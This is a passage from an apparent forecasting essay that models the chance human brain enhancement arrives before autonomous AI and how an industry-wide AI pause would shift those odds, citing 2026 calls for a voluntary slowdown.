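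The model is also too generous to enhancement in the near term. With a median of 15 years, it gives a 21% chance of success within five years, although no trial in healthy people has begun. Suppose instead that enhancement can't arrive for five years, and that its median is ten years after that. The overall median is still 15 years, but the probability becomes

2^(−5/m) × m / (m + 10)

where m is the AI median. That is 12% for an AI median of 4 years and 61% for 24. The minimum delay hardly matters if AI is far away, but nearly halves the chances of augmentation if AI is close.

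### How progress on one path changes the other

The two dates aren't independent. AI already helps to decode speech from implants, and it could help researchers design electrodes, analyse recordings and find useful patterns of stimulation. If AI halved the time needed for enhancement from 15 years to 7.5, and autonomous AI still took 4 years to arrive, the chance that enhancement comes first would rise from 21% to 35%.

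But the same tools speed up AI research. If they halved both medians, the chance would stay at 21%. AI improves the odds of merging first only if it speeds up neuroscience more than AI research, and it probably doesn't. An AI researcher can test an idea on a computer in hours, but better analysis can't shorten a trial that must follow patients for two years. A thinking machine may speed up neuroscience enormously, but by then machines will already have come first, so it can only shorten the wait for enhancement.

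The reader who estimated 50 to 75 years left neuroscience for machine learning when he came to think AI was closer, and later moved to AI safety. If many researchers react as he did, forecasts of early AI will themselves delay enhancement.

A pause in AI would make it more likely that enhancement comes first. If nobody could build a thinking machine for five years and the medians of 4 years for AI and 15 for enhancement applied otherwise, the chance in the simple model would rise from 21% to 37%. A 20-year pause, roughly what the former neuroscientist thought necessary, would raise it to 69%. If the median for enhancement were 60 years, though, a 20-year pause would raise the chance only from 6% to 26%. The neuroscientist thought it would be easier to extend the pause than to speed up enhancement research.

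In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown in AI development, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar appeal that month. President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, disagreed.

A partial pause may achieve little. In August, after OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, the computing power it gave to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI found that about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. To give enhancement more time, a pause would have to cover the whole industry and last for years. It would help most if it stopped companies from training more capable models but let neuroscientists keep using existing ones.
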